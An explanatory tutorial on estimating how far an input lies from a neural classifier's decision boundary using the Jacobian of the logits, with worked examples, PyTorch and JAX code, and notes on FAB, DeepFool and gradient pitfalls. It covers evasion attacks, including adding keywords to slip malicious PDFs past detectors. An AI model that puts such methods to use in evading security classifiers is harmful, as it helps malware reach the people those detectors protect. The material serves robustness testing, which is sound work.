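# Estimating the distance to a decision boundary from the Jacobian of the logits, and its use in evasion attacks

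## Logits, decision boundaries and evasion attacks

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "whale" or "turtle" for a photograph, or "legitimate" or "malicious" for a file. The distance from an input to the classifier's decision boundary is the size of the smallest change that moves the input into another class, so it measures how easily someone can fool the classifier at that input. Computing this distance exactly is impractical for a large neural network, but attackers and people who test models against attack can estimate it quickly from the network's derivatives.

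### Logits and class regions

A classifier with $K$ classes is a function $f$ that takes a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers and returns $K$ numbers, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. Each of these raw scores is a logit. A network that recognises handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels has $d = 784$ and $K = 10$. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_{k} f_k(x).$$

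Most networks then convert the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't change the label. Multiplying every logit by ten or adding a hundred to all of them doesn't change the label either, so a logit of 12 means nothing by itself. The gap between two logits means more, because adding a constant to both leaves it unchanged, but it has no fixed unit, because multiplying both by ten makes it ten times larger.

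A toy classifier helps here. Let the input have two coordinates, $x = (x_1, x_2)$, and let there be three classes with logits $f_A = x_1$, $f_B = x_2$ and $f_C = 0$. At the input $(3, 1)$ the logits are 3, 1 and 0, so the label is A. Class A wins wherever $x_1$ is at least as large as both $x_2$ and zero. In general the region of class $c$ is

$$\{x : f_c(x) \ge f_k(x) \text{ for every } k\}.$$

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits are equal. In the toy example, it consists of three straight rays that meet at the origin. Equal logits place an input on the boundary only if they are the two highest. At $(-2, -2)$, for example, the logits of A and B are equal, but C's logit of 0 is higher, and the point lies well inside C's region.

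The toy logits are linear, so the regions have straight sides. With more coordinates, a linear classifier's region for each class is a polyhedron with one flat face for each neighbouring class. A neural network's regions do not have this simple shape.

### Evasion attacks

An evasion attack changes an input at test time so that a trained model misclassifies it, without altering the training data or the weights. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) tested such attacks on malicious-PDF detectors that used the counts of about 100 keywords in each file. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt it, so the simulated attacker could only add keywords. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear detector.

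That attacker had white-box access, meaning they could read the model's weights and compute its gradients. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a black-box attack as one in which the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Any method that uses the Jacobian of the logits needs white-box access to some model, though not necessarily to the target. Biggio and colleagues also simulated an attacker who collected 100 sample files, used the target detector to label them, trained a substitute on those labels and computed gradients on the substitute. Without further refinement, this attacker succeeded only slightly less often than the one with full access.

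Evasion attacks use gradients because random noise is a very poor attack. The decision boundary is close in a few directions and far away in most, and the gradient points towards the close ones. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested random noise on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units. Perturbations optimised against the network reduced its accuracy to zero at an average size of 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, with pixel values between 0 and 1). Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, about five times as large, caused errors on only 5% of the images.

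Evasion attacks take two forms. A fixed-budget attack searches for the most damaging perturbation up to a stated size, while a minimal-perturbation attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, calls these FixedBudget and MinNorm.

A fixed budget is a reasonable choice for studying real adversaries. Biggio and colleagues point out that a defender can easily stop an input that only just crosses the boundary by shifting the decision threshold slightly. A sensible attacker would therefore use the whole budget to get a confident misclassification. As a measurement, though, the minimal perturbation is more informative because it does not depend on the choice of budget.

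It also yields robust accuracy, the usual summary of a model's resistance to attack. This is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly when an attack may use perturbations up to a stated size, called the budget. Suppose a model classifies all four inputs in a test set correctly, and the smallest perturbations that fool it have sizes 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4. Its robust accuracy is 100% for budgets below 0.2, 75% at 0.3, 50% at 0.6, and zero from 1.4 upwards. One run of a minimal-perturbation attack gives this whole curve, whereas a fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each budget. Both give only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because an attack can miss a perturbation that would fool the model.

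### Norms and the minimal perturbation

"Smallest" needs a measure of size, and three are in common use. For a perturbation $\delta = (\delta_1, \dots, \delta_d)$,

$$\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The l1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, the l2 norm is the straight-line distance, and the l-infinity norm is the size of the largest single change.

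In the toy classifier, the perturbation $(-1, 1)$ moves the input from $(3, 1)$ to $(2, 2)$, on the boundary between A and B. Its size is 2 in l1, about 1.41 in l2 and 1 in l-infinity. The perturbation $(-2, 0)$ moves the original input to $(1, 1)$, on the same boundary, and its size is 2 in all three norms. The two perturbations are the same size in l1, but $(-1, 1)$ is smaller in l2 and l-infinity because it spreads the change over both coordinates. More generally, a perturbation made of many tiny changes is small in l-infinity, while one made of a few large changes can still be small in l1.

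The right norm depends on the application. In the PDF case, the l1 norm is the number of keywords the attacker has added. For images, a typical l-infinity budget is 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

With a norm in hand, the minimal perturbation becomes the solution of an optimisation problem. In the form that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, give it, for an input $x$ of class $c$:

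$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{k \ne c} f_k(x + \delta) \ge f_c(x + \delta), \quad x + \delta \in C.$$

The first constraint requires some other logit to be at least as large as the logit of class $c$. The second keeps the perturbed input valid. For an image, $C$ is the set of vectors whose entries all lie between 0 and 1. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label, the target class, replaces the first constraint with the requirement that the target class have the largest logit.

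### Why the exact answer is hard to find

The problem is non-convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Optimisation over convex sets is comparatively easy because a search cannot get stuck in a local optimum. The set of inputs that fool a classifier is not convex even in the toy example, where the points $(4, 5)$ and $(-1, -5)$ are labelled B and C but their midpoint $(1.5, 0)$ is labelled A.

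For a linear classifier, the distance to the decision boundary is easy to compute. One computes the distance to the boundary with each rival class and keeps the smallest. The activation functions in a neural network make the problem harder. The most common one is the ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which passes positive values through and replaces negative ones with zero. If we fix which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network is linear and the problem is easy again. But $n$ ReLUs allow up to $2^n$ such patterns, which is about $10^{90}$ for $n = 300$.

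Almost certainly, no algorithm can avoid going through the patterns in every case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. A fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for thousands of others, for which researchers have found none in decades of work.

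Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of the form "this or that or that". Write true as 1 and false as 0. For a clause with entries $q_1, q_2, q_3$, a single ReLU computes

$$y = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3),$$

which is 1 if at least one entry is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these values. The sum equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies all of them, so anyone who can tell whether the network ever reaches that output can solve the puzzle. (A further gadget keeps the inputs close to 0 or 1.)

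This result covers general input and output conditions, but the distance problem is similarly hard. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, showed that certifying that no input within a given l-infinity distance changes the label is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. Co-NP is the class of problems in which a "no" answer has a short proof. Wurm's version of the question takes only polynomial time for purely linear networks. An appendix to *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) shows that the fixed-budget problem, finding the worst perturbation inside a box, is NP-hard for ReLU networks. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) reports that the general verification problem is co-NP-complete even when layers are only four units wide.

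The minimal l1 perturbation is also hard to approximate. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about $\ln n$ of the minimum, where $n$ is the number of neurons. The theorem concerns the limit of large $n$, but for scale, $\ln n$ is about 9 at 10,000 neurons.

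These are all worst-case results. They show that hard networks exist, but not how hard the networks people train in practice are. Exact solvers work on small networks, although a solver could take a few hours on a single input to a network with 300 hidden neurons.

Wurm (2026) shows in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that if the weights may vary within small ranges, verification becomes hard even for networks with no ReLUs. Weights in successive layers multiply one another, so the problem is no longer linear in the unknowns.

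### The linear approximation

The way out is to pretend, for a moment, that the network is linear. The gradient $\nabla f_k(x)$ is the vector of the logit's $d$ partial derivatives, one for each input coordinate, and it says how fast the logit rises as each coordinate grows. The first-order approximation, or first-order Taylor expansion, uses it to predict the logit at a nearby input:

$$f_k(x + \delta) \approx f_k(x) + \nabla f_k(x) \cdot \delta.$$

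The dot stands for multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the products. For example, the function $x^2$ has derivative 6 at $x = 3$. For a step of 0.1, the approximation predicts 9.6, and the true value is 9.61. For a step of 1, it predicts 15, and the true value is 16. The approximation gets worse as the step grows. For a ReLU network, it is exact until some ReLU switches on or off, because the network is linear up to that point.

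The method relies on the logits being almost linear near an input. If they were exactly linear, the distance to the boundary between two classes would be the difference between their logits divided by the norm of the difference between their gradients.

In the toy example, the gap between A and B at $(3, 1)$ is 2. The gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and their difference has l2 length $\sqrt{2}$. The formula gives $2/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, which is the l2 distance found above. Dividing by the length of the gradient difference also makes the estimate independent of the logits' scale. Multiplying every logit by ten makes both the gap and the gradients ten times larger, so the ratio doesn't change.

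The formula cannot guarantee an accurate estimate of the distance. Gradients take only polynomial time to compute, so the theorem of Weng and colleagues applies to any estimate built from them. Unless P = NP, any such estimate must be badly wrong on some ReLU networks. Experiments are needed to measure how wrong it is on ordinary trained networks.

### Origins and present use

Biggio and colleagues presented the first gradient-based evasion attack on nonlinear classifiers in 2013. Besides attacking the PDF detectors, they changed an image of a 3 until a linear classifier classified it as a 7. In the same year, Szegedy and colleagues found that imperceptible changes could fool deep image classifiers, and named the altered images "adversarial examples". They sought the smallest l2 perturbation that reaches a given target class, described finding it exactly as a hard problem, and approximated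 it with a general-purpose optimiser. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) was the first of these attacks to use the distance formula, which it applied to deep networks by recomputing the linear approximation after every step.

DeepFool was introduced as a tool for assessing how robust a classifier is, and testers adopted it. By the time of the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the library included a ready-made DeepFool function. A weak attack leads testers to overestimate the distance to the boundary, which makes a fragile model look safe. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found that different implementations of the same attack could give significantly different results. They also found five programming errors in the attack code.

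## Computing the Jacobian by backpropagating from the logits

The distance formula needs the logits at an input, which one run of the network supplies, and the gradient of each logit. Stacking the $K$ gradients as rows gives the Jacobian of the logits:

$$J(x) = \begin{pmatrix} \nabla f_1(x)^\top \\ \vdots \\ \nabla f_K(x)^\top \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{ki} = \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_i}.$$

The Jacobian of the logits has one row per class and one column per input coordinate. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients for training, can compute this matrix by starting from the logits instead of the loss, which is a single number that measures how wrong a prediction is.

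### What one backward pass computes

A network is a chain of layers, and by the chain rule its Jacobian is the product of the layers' Jacobians. With three layers, $J = J_3 J_2 J_1$, where $J_1$ belongs to the layer nearest the input. Multiplying these large matrices together would be slow. Reverse-mode differentiation, the general name for backpropagation, avoids it by choosing a vector $v$ of $K$ numbers, called the seed, and working from the left:

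$$v^\top J = \big((v^\top J_3)\, J_2\big)\, J_1 = \sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k \nabla f_k(x)^\top.$$

Every step multiplies a vector by a matrix, which takes little compute. The result is a vector-Jacobian product, a sum of the Jacobian's rows weighted by the entries of the seed. A one-hot seed, with a 1 in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere, gives row $k$, so the $K$ one-hot seeds together give the whole matrix.

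The distance formula uses only gradient differences, each a rival class's row of the Jacobian minus the predicted class's row. Backpropagating a seed with 1 at the rival class, $-1$ at the predicted class and 0 elsewhere computes this difference, so the seed doesn't have to be one-hot. An attacker targeting one class therefore needs one backward pass, and $K - 1$ passes cover every rival.

According to the documentation of JAX, a Python library for numerical computing, evaluating a function together with one vector-Jacobian product takes about three times the arithmetic of evaluating the function alone. That ratio doesn't depend on the number of input coordinates. The drawback is that the backward pass reuses intermediate values from the forward pass, so its memory use grows with the network's depth.

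### A three-class example

Take a network with two inputs, three hidden units and three classes:

$$f(x) = W_2 \max(0, W_1 x) + b, \quad W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ -3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At the input $(1, 1)$, the first layer gives $(1, 1, -1)$. The ReLU turns this into $(1, 1, 0)$, so the third hidden unit is off. The logits are $2 + 1 = 3$ for class 1, $2$ for class 2 and $-1 + 5 - 3 = 1$ for class 3, so the network predicts class 1.

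To get class 3's row of the Jacobian, start from the seed $(0, 0, 1)$ and go backwards:

1. Multiplying by $W_2$ gives $(-1, 5, 1)$, the rate at which class 3's logit rises with each hidden unit.
2. The third hidden unit is off, so a small change to the input has no effect through it. The backward pass sets its entry to zero, which leaves $(-1, 5, 0)$.
3. Multiplying by $W_1$ gives $-1 \cdot (1, 0) + 5 \cdot (0, 1) + 0 \cdot (1, -2) = (-1, 5)$.

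The other two seeds work the same way, and the full matrix is

$$J(1,1) = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 \\ -1 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the gradient difference between class 3 and class 1, the seed is $(-1, 0, 1)$. The three steps give $(-3, 4, 1)$, then $(-3, 4, 0)$, then $(-3, 4)$, which is the third row of the Jacobian minus the first. For the difference between class 2 and class 1, the seed $(-1, 1, 0)$ gives $(0, -1)$.

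This Jacobian is exact, and it stays the same as long as the first two hidden units are on and the third is off. The third unit switches on when $x_1$ exceeds $2x_2$, which changes the second and third rows.

The same calculation in PyTorch, the most widely used library for training neural networks, looks like this:

```python
import torch
from torch.func import jacrev

W1 = torch.tensor([[1., 0.], [0., 1.], [1., -2.]])
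W2 = torch.tensor([[2., 1., 0.], [2., 0., 1.], [-1., 5., 1.]])
b = torch.tensor([0., 0., -3.])

def logits(x):
    return W2 @ torch.relu(W1 @ x) + b

x = torch.tensor([1., 1.], requires_grad=True)

J = jacrev(logits)(x)                      # (2, 1), (2, 0), (-1, 5)

seed = torch.tensor([-1., 0., 1.])         # class 3 minus class 1
g, = torch.autograd.grad(logits(x), x, grad_outputs=seed)   # (-3, 4)
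```

### Loops, batches and forward mode

The simplest way to compute the whole matrix is to loop over the classes, running one backward pass for each. PyTorch's `torch.autograd.grad` takes the seed in its `grad_outputs` argument, and `retain_graph=True` keeps the intermediate values for the next pass. The function also accepts a stack of seeds with `is_grads_batched=True`.

Batching the seeds is usually faster than looping over them. The official PyTorch tutorial *Jacobians, Hessians, hvp, vhp, and more* (2023) builds the batched version from `vjp`, which returns a function that maps a seed to its vector-Jacobian product, and `vmap`, which makes a function written for one vector work on a stack of them. The library's `jacrev` function combines the two. On a one-layer network with 16 inputs and 16 outputs, the loop took 1.50 milliseconds and `jacrev` took 0.44.

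JAX also has a `jacrev` function. It passes the identity matrix, whose rows are the one-hot seeds, through a batched backward pass. In a timing on the same documentation page, JAX took 70.5 milliseconds to process 128 seeds in a loop and 3.46 milliseconds in a batch. Both timings come from tiny models, where the fixed overhead of starting each operation takes most of the time. A large network can keep a graphics processor busy with a single seed, so batching should save less time there.

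Forward-mode differentiation instead starts from a change $u$ to the input and carries it through the layers to get $Ju$, the rate at which each logit changes along $u$. A one-hot $u$ gives one column of the Jacobian, so the full matrix takes $d$ passes. This suits functions with few inputs and many outputs, but classifiers generally have many inputs and few outputs. In the tutorial's test with 2,048 inputs and 32 outputs, PyTorch took 0.52 milliseconds in reverse mode and 6.72 in forward mode. With the two sizes swapped, reverse mode took 8.44 milliseconds and forward mode took 0.80.

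A single forward-mode pass can still check a gradient difference. In the example, the direction $(-0.6, 0.8)$ is the gradient difference $(-3, 4)$ scaled to length 1. The pass multiplies the Jacobian by this direction, giving $(-0.4, -1.2, 4.6)$. Class 3's logit rises by 4.6 per unit of distance and class 1's falls by 0.4, so the gap closes by 5 per unit, which matches the length of $(-3, 4)$.

| Result | PyTorch | JAX | Products computed |
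|---|---|---|---|
| One row, or one gradient difference | `torch.autograd.grad` with a seed | `jax.vjp` with a seed | 1 |
| All rows, in a loop | `torch.func.jacrev` with `chunk_size=1` | a loop over `jax.vjp` | $K$ |
| All rows, in a batch | `torch.func.jacrev` | `jax.jacrev` | $K$ |
| All columns, in a batch | `torch.func.jacfwd` | `jax.jacfwd` | $d$ |

PyTorch also has an older function, `torch.autograd.functional.jacobian`, which runs one backward pass per row by default. Its documentation describes its batched option as experimental and recommends `torch.func.jacrev` for speed.

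PyTorch stores a network as an object that holds its own weights, but `jacrev` takes a plain function. The usual solution, described in *Computing batch Jacobian efficiently*, a thread on PyTorch's user forum, is to call the network through `functional_call`, which takes the weights as an argument, and apply `vmap(jacrev(...))` over the batch of inputs. This gives one $K \times d$ matrix per input. With a different choice of argument, the same call can instead differentiate with respect to the weights, which matters for attacks that change the model.

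Attack libraries wrap this computation in their own functions. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's `class_gradient` method returns the gradients for every class, or for only one class if the caller passes a label. The caller can also pass a separate label for each input in the batch. Torchattacks, a PyTorch library, uses a loop to compute the Jacobian in its version of FAB, Croce and Hein's attack. It runs a backward pass from a one-hot seed for each class, then subtracts the correct class's row from all the others. Its targeted version subtracts the logits first and runs a single backward pass.

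### Time and memory

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, so $d = 3{,}072$ and the Jacobian has 30,720 entries, which take about 120 kilobytes as 32-bit numbers. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and networks usually take its images at 224 by 224 pixels, so $d = 150{,}528$. The Jacobian then has about 150 million entries and takes about 600 megabytes for one image. A batch of 64 images would need nearly 39 gigabytes.

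The `chunk_size` argument of PyTorch's `torch.func.jacrev` limits how many rows it computes at a time, which reduces the working memory but not the size of the finished matrix. Someone who only wants distances can avoid storing the matrix by computing one gradient difference at a time, recording its norm and discarding the vector. An attack that also needs the direction to the nearest boundary can keep the vector for the nearest one found so far.

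The time needed to compute a Jacobian is less clear from the literature, because papers count backward passes differently. Croce and Hein say that a single backward pass can in principle produce the full $K \times d$ matrix, and they count one backward and two forward passes per iteration of FAB. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, count one backward pass per row. Their method uses a version of the distance formula to rank 100 candidate classes, which they count as 100 backward passes, and then attacks the best nine.

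Computing the Jacobian can be counted as one backward pass or as $K$, depending on whether we count library calls or arithmetic. Backpropagating from one seed gives $d$ numbers, not the full $K \times d$ Jacobian. But a program can put $K$ copies of the input in a batch, seed each copy with a different logit, and backpropagate through the whole batch in one library call. The computer still does the arithmetic of $K$ passes and holds $K$ sets of intermediate gradients. `vmap` does much the same without copying the input.

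Counting each row of the Jacobian as a backward pass reflects the work involved better than counting the whole Jacobian as one. With ten classes, an iteration of untargeted FAB then takes ten backward and two forward passes, or twelve in total instead of three. The choice of count affects comparisons that allow each attack the same number of passes, but not comparisons of measured running time. Croce and Hein acknowledge that the Jacobian takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. For ImageNet, they recommend a targeted version that computes only the gradient of the target's logit minus the original class's logit, so the number of backward passes doesn't depend on $K$.

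On ImageNet, computing the full Jacobian for one image takes 1,000 backward passes. Melamed and colleagues assume that a backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass, while by the JAX figure it takes up to twice as much. Either way, the Jacobian takes at least as much compute as classifying 1,000 images. Iterative attacks recompute it at every step, which is a good reason to limit them to a few classes.

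*Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* trains networks to have small Jacobians by penalising the sum of the squares of all the entries. Computing this sum exactly takes $K$ backward passes, but backpropagating one random seed of length 1 and multiplying the squared length of the result by $K$ gives an unbiased estimate. In the example, the exact sum is $4 + 1 + 4 + 0 + 1 + 25 = 35$. The estimate for a single image is noisy, but the noise partly cancels over a batch, and in the paper's experiments one random seed per image trained networks about as well as the exact sum did. This method doesn't help compute distances, because the sum is a total over all classes and the distance formula needs the gradient difference for each rival separately.

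### Why start from the logits

Most classifiers end in a softmax layer, so it is tempting to start the backward pass from the probabilities. Write $p = (p_1, \dots, p_K)$ for the probabilities. By the chain rule, their Jacobian is the softmax's own Jacobian times that of the logits:

$$J_p = \left(\operatorname{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\right) J, \qquad \nabla p_k = p_k \Big( \nabla f_k - \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j \Big).$$

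Here $\operatorname{diag}(p)$ is the diagonal matrix of the probabilities. As the network becomes more confident, one probability approaches 1 and the others approach 0. The rows for the unlikely classes approach zero because their factor $p_k$ does, and the row for the likely class approaches zero because the weighted average in the bracket approaches that class's own row. The whole Jacobian of the probabilities therefore approaches zero, and the softmax is said to be saturated.

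Even without saturation, probabilities make the linear approximation worse because the softmax adds its own curvature. In the example, the probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The gap between classes 1 and 3 is 0.575, and the gradient of $p_3 - p_1$ has length 0.602, which gives an estimated distance of 0.95. The logits give $2/5 = 0.4$, which is the true distance here because the network is linear all the way to that boundary.

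Logarithms of probabilities don't have this problem. Since $\log p_k = f_k - \log \sum_j e^{f_j}$, and the second term is the same for every class,

$$\log p_k - \log p_c = f_k - f_c.$$

The gaps between log-probabilities equal the gaps between logits, and the gradient differences are equal too. A model that outputs log-probabilities therefore works equally well, provided it computes them directly from the logits. A program that computes the softmax first and then takes logarithms may take the logarithm of zero. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has a setting for whether a model outputs logits or probabilities, and its documentation recommends logits where possible.

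The other common starting point is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_c$ for the correct class $c$, which is what most classifiers minimise in training. Many fixed-budget attacks follow its gradient, because it takes only one backward pass:

$$\nabla(-\log p_c) = \sum_{k \ne c} p_k \left( \nabla f_k - \nabla f_c \right).$$

This is a sum of the gradient differences, each weighted by the rival's probability. The individual differences can't be recovered from the sum, so it can't be used to identify the nearest boundary. The weights don't depend on distance either. In the example, the gradient is $0.245 \cdot (0, -1) + 0.090 \cdot (-3, 4) \approx (-0.27, 0.12)$. Class 2 gets the larger weight because its logit is higher, although the boundary with class 3 is closer.

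Scaling up the logits makes this worse, although it changes no labels. Training that makes a network more confident has a similar effect. Suppose we multiply the weights and biases of the example's last layer by 10, so that the logits are 30, 20 and 10. The probabilities of classes 2 and 3 fall to about $4.5 \times 10^{-5}$ and $2 \times 10^{-9}$. Class 2 now dominates the sum, and the gradient points almost exactly along $(0, -1)$, toward the more distant boundary.

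At a factor of 20, the computed direction is wrong. The logits are 60, 40 and 20, and class 2's probability is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. A 32-bit number carries about seven significant digits, so the probability of class 1, the predicted class, rounds to exactly 1. Its contribution to the gradient, $(p_1 - 1)\nabla f_1$, becomes zero, which leaves only class 2's row. The computed gradient therefore points along $(1, 0)$ instead of the true direction, $(0, -1)$. A small step along $(1, 0)$ raises the logits of classes 1 and 2 at the same rate and lowers class 3's, so it doesn't narrow the gap between class 1's logit and either of the others.

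At a factor of 200, the logits are 600, 400 and 200, and class 2's probability is $e^{-200}$, or about $10^{-87}$. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. The stored probabilities are exactly 1, 0 and 0, so the cross-entropy gradient is exactly $(0, 0)$ and an attack that follows it can't move. Croce and Hein show that this happens to every correctly classified input once the scale is large enough, and some published models were saturated enough that attacks failed in this way.

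A factor of 200 doesn't change the distances computed from the logits, because the gaps and the gradient differences grow in proportion. The gaps are 200 and 400, and the gradient differences are $(0, -200)$ and $(-600, 800)$. Switching to 64-bit numbers only partly fixes the cross-entropy gradient. They can represent $10^{-87}$, so the gradient is no longer zero, but class 1's probability still rounds to 1 and the gradient still points in the wrong direction.

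### Common mistakes

Code that computes the Jacobian incorrectly usually still runs and returns a matrix of the right shape, so it helps to know the symptoms of a mistake.

Leaving the network in training mode is an easy mistake. Dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training, makes the Jacobian differ between two calls on the same input. In training mode, batch normalisation rescales each hidden unit by its mean and variance over the current batch, so an image's logits depend on the other images in the batch. It also updates its stored averages on every forward pass, so computing the Jacobian alters the model. In PyTorch, `model.eval()` turns off all of this behaviour.

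The second mistake is to leave out the scaling of the input. Most image classifiers subtract a mean from each pixel and divide by a constant before the first layer. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* uses a mean of 0.1307 and a divisor of 0.3081. Differentiating with respect to the scaled pixels then gives gradients that are 0.3081 times the right size, and distances that are too large by a factor of $1/0.3081 \approx 3.2$. Every distance is off by the same factor if all pixels share one constant, but colour images often have a different constant for each channel, which makes the gradient's direction wrong as well. The remedy is to include the scaling in the function being differentiated. A similar error occurs if the model's code wraps a step in `torch.no_grad()`, which makes PyTorch treat the result as a constant. In PyTorch's example, $x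 - x^2$ is computed with the square inside such a block, and the derivative comes out as 1 instead of $1 - 2x$.

PyTorch adds gradients together by default, which can cause problems with batches. Often, though, each input affects only its own logits. One can then sum logit $k$ over the whole batch and run one backward pass, and each input receives row $k$ of its own Jacobian. Torchattacks relies on this in its targeted attack. The method fails if inputs influence one another's logits, as they do under batch normalisation in training mode. *How to calculate Jacobians for a batch*, another forum thread, discusses a network that takes 1,024 points with three coordinates each and connects every input to every output. Summing that network's outputs mixes the gradients of different points, so the correct calculation takes 3,072 backward passes.

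A simpler version of the error comes from the `backward()` method, which adds each new gradient to the one already stored. If a loop over classes doesn't reset the stored gradient, the example's rows come out as $(2, 1)$, $(4, 1)$ and $(3, 6)$, each the sum of the correct rows so far. Copying one input several times and differentiating with respect to the original also adds the gradients together, and returns only the total, $(3, 6)$.

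The older `jacobian` function computes the derivative of every output in the batch with respect to every input in the batch. In PyTorch's example, a batch of four two-dimensional inputs to a model with two outputs produces an array of shape 4 by 2 by 4 by 2. For 64 CIFAR-10 images, the array would take about 500 megabytes, and all but a 64th of it should be zeros. On a small batch, the full array can be used to test whether the inputs are interacting, because they are if any of the entries that should be zero isn't.

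The most general safeguard is a finite-difference check, which changes each input coordinate slightly, reruns the network and compares the rate of change in the logits with the Jacobian. In the example, raising $x_2$ from 1 to 1.01 raises class 3's logit from 1 to 1.05, a slope of 5, which matches the Jacobian. PyTorch's `torch.autograd.gradcheck.gradcheck` automates this. The function it checks has to take the raw pixels as input, or the check will pass even if the Jacobian omits the input scaling.

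The check's default step is $10^{-6}$, which suits 64-bit numbers. Near a logit of 3, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ apart, so rounding error is too large for such a small step. In *Why is nn.Linear failing gradcheck?*, a forum user hit this problem with an ordinary linear layer. The advice was to convert everything to 64-bit or raise the step to $10^{-3}$ or $10^{-4}$, but the user found that only $10^{-2}$ worked.

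The check can also fail on a correct Jacobian if the input lies exactly where a ReLU switches. At $(2, 1)$, the input to the example's third hidden unit is zero, so class 2's logit has slope 3 when $x_1$ rises and slope 2 when it falls. Stepping both ways and averaging gives 2.5, while PyTorch, which uses 0 as the ReLU's derivative at zero, returns 2. Moving the input slightly and repeating the check shows whether this is the cause.

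## Turning the Jacobian into a distance to the nearest boundary

Once the logits and their Jacobian are known, estimating the distance to the boundary with each rival class takes one subtraction, one norm and one division. The estimate uses the formula for the distance from a point to a plane, applied to the linear approximation of the logits.

### From a point to a hyperplane

A hyperplane is the set of points $z$ that satisfy one linear equation, $w \cdot z + b = 0$. In two dimensions it is a line and in three it is a plane. The vector $w$ is perpendicular to it. To find the distance from a point $x$, write $z = x + \delta$, which turns the equation into

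$$w \cdot \delta = -(w \cdot x + b),$$

and look for the shortest $\delta$ that satisfies it. In the l2 norm, $w \cdot \delta$ is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The right-hand side doesn't depend on $\delta$, so $\delta$ is shortest when the cosine is 1 or $-1$, which means that $\delta$ runs parallel to $w$. The closest point, as Chan (2020), in *Min-Distance Attacks*, writes it, is

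$$x^* = x - \frac{w \cdot x + b}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w,$$

and it lies at a distance of $|w \cdot x + b| / \|w\|_2$ from $x$.

Now let $c$ be the predicted class and $k$ a rival. Write $g_k = f_c(x) - f_k(x)$ for the logit gap and $w_k = \nabla f_k(x) - \nabla f_c(x)$ for the gradient difference. The linear approximations of the two logits are equal when

$$f_k(x) + \nabla f_k(x) \cdot \delta = f_c(x) + \nabla f_c(x) \cdot \delta, \quad \text{that is,} \quad w_k \cdot \delta = g_k.$$

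This is a hyperplane again, so the shortest $\delta$ has length

$$d_k = \frac{g_k}{\|w_k\|_2}.$$

This ratio is the linearised distance to class $k$. In the three-class example, the logits at $(1, 1)$ are 3, 2 and 1. Class 2 has a gap of 1 and a gradient difference of $(0, -1)$, so its distance is 1. Class 3 has a gap of 2 and a gradient difference of $(-3, 4)$, whose length is 5, so its distance is $2/5 = 0.4$. The nearest boundary is therefore the one with class 3, even though class 2 has the second-highest logit.

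Melamed and colleagues explain the ratio as a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the gap between the rival class's logit and the current class's logit, and the speed is the norm of the gradient difference, which is how fast the gap closes per unit of perturbation in the best direction. Class 3's gap is twice as large as class 2's but closes five times as fast, so the estimated distance to its boundary is smaller.

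### Other norms

Only the denominator changes when we measure the perturbation in another norm. It is the fastest rate at which a perturbation of size 1 can close the gap, and that rate depends on which perturbations have size 1 in the chosen norm.

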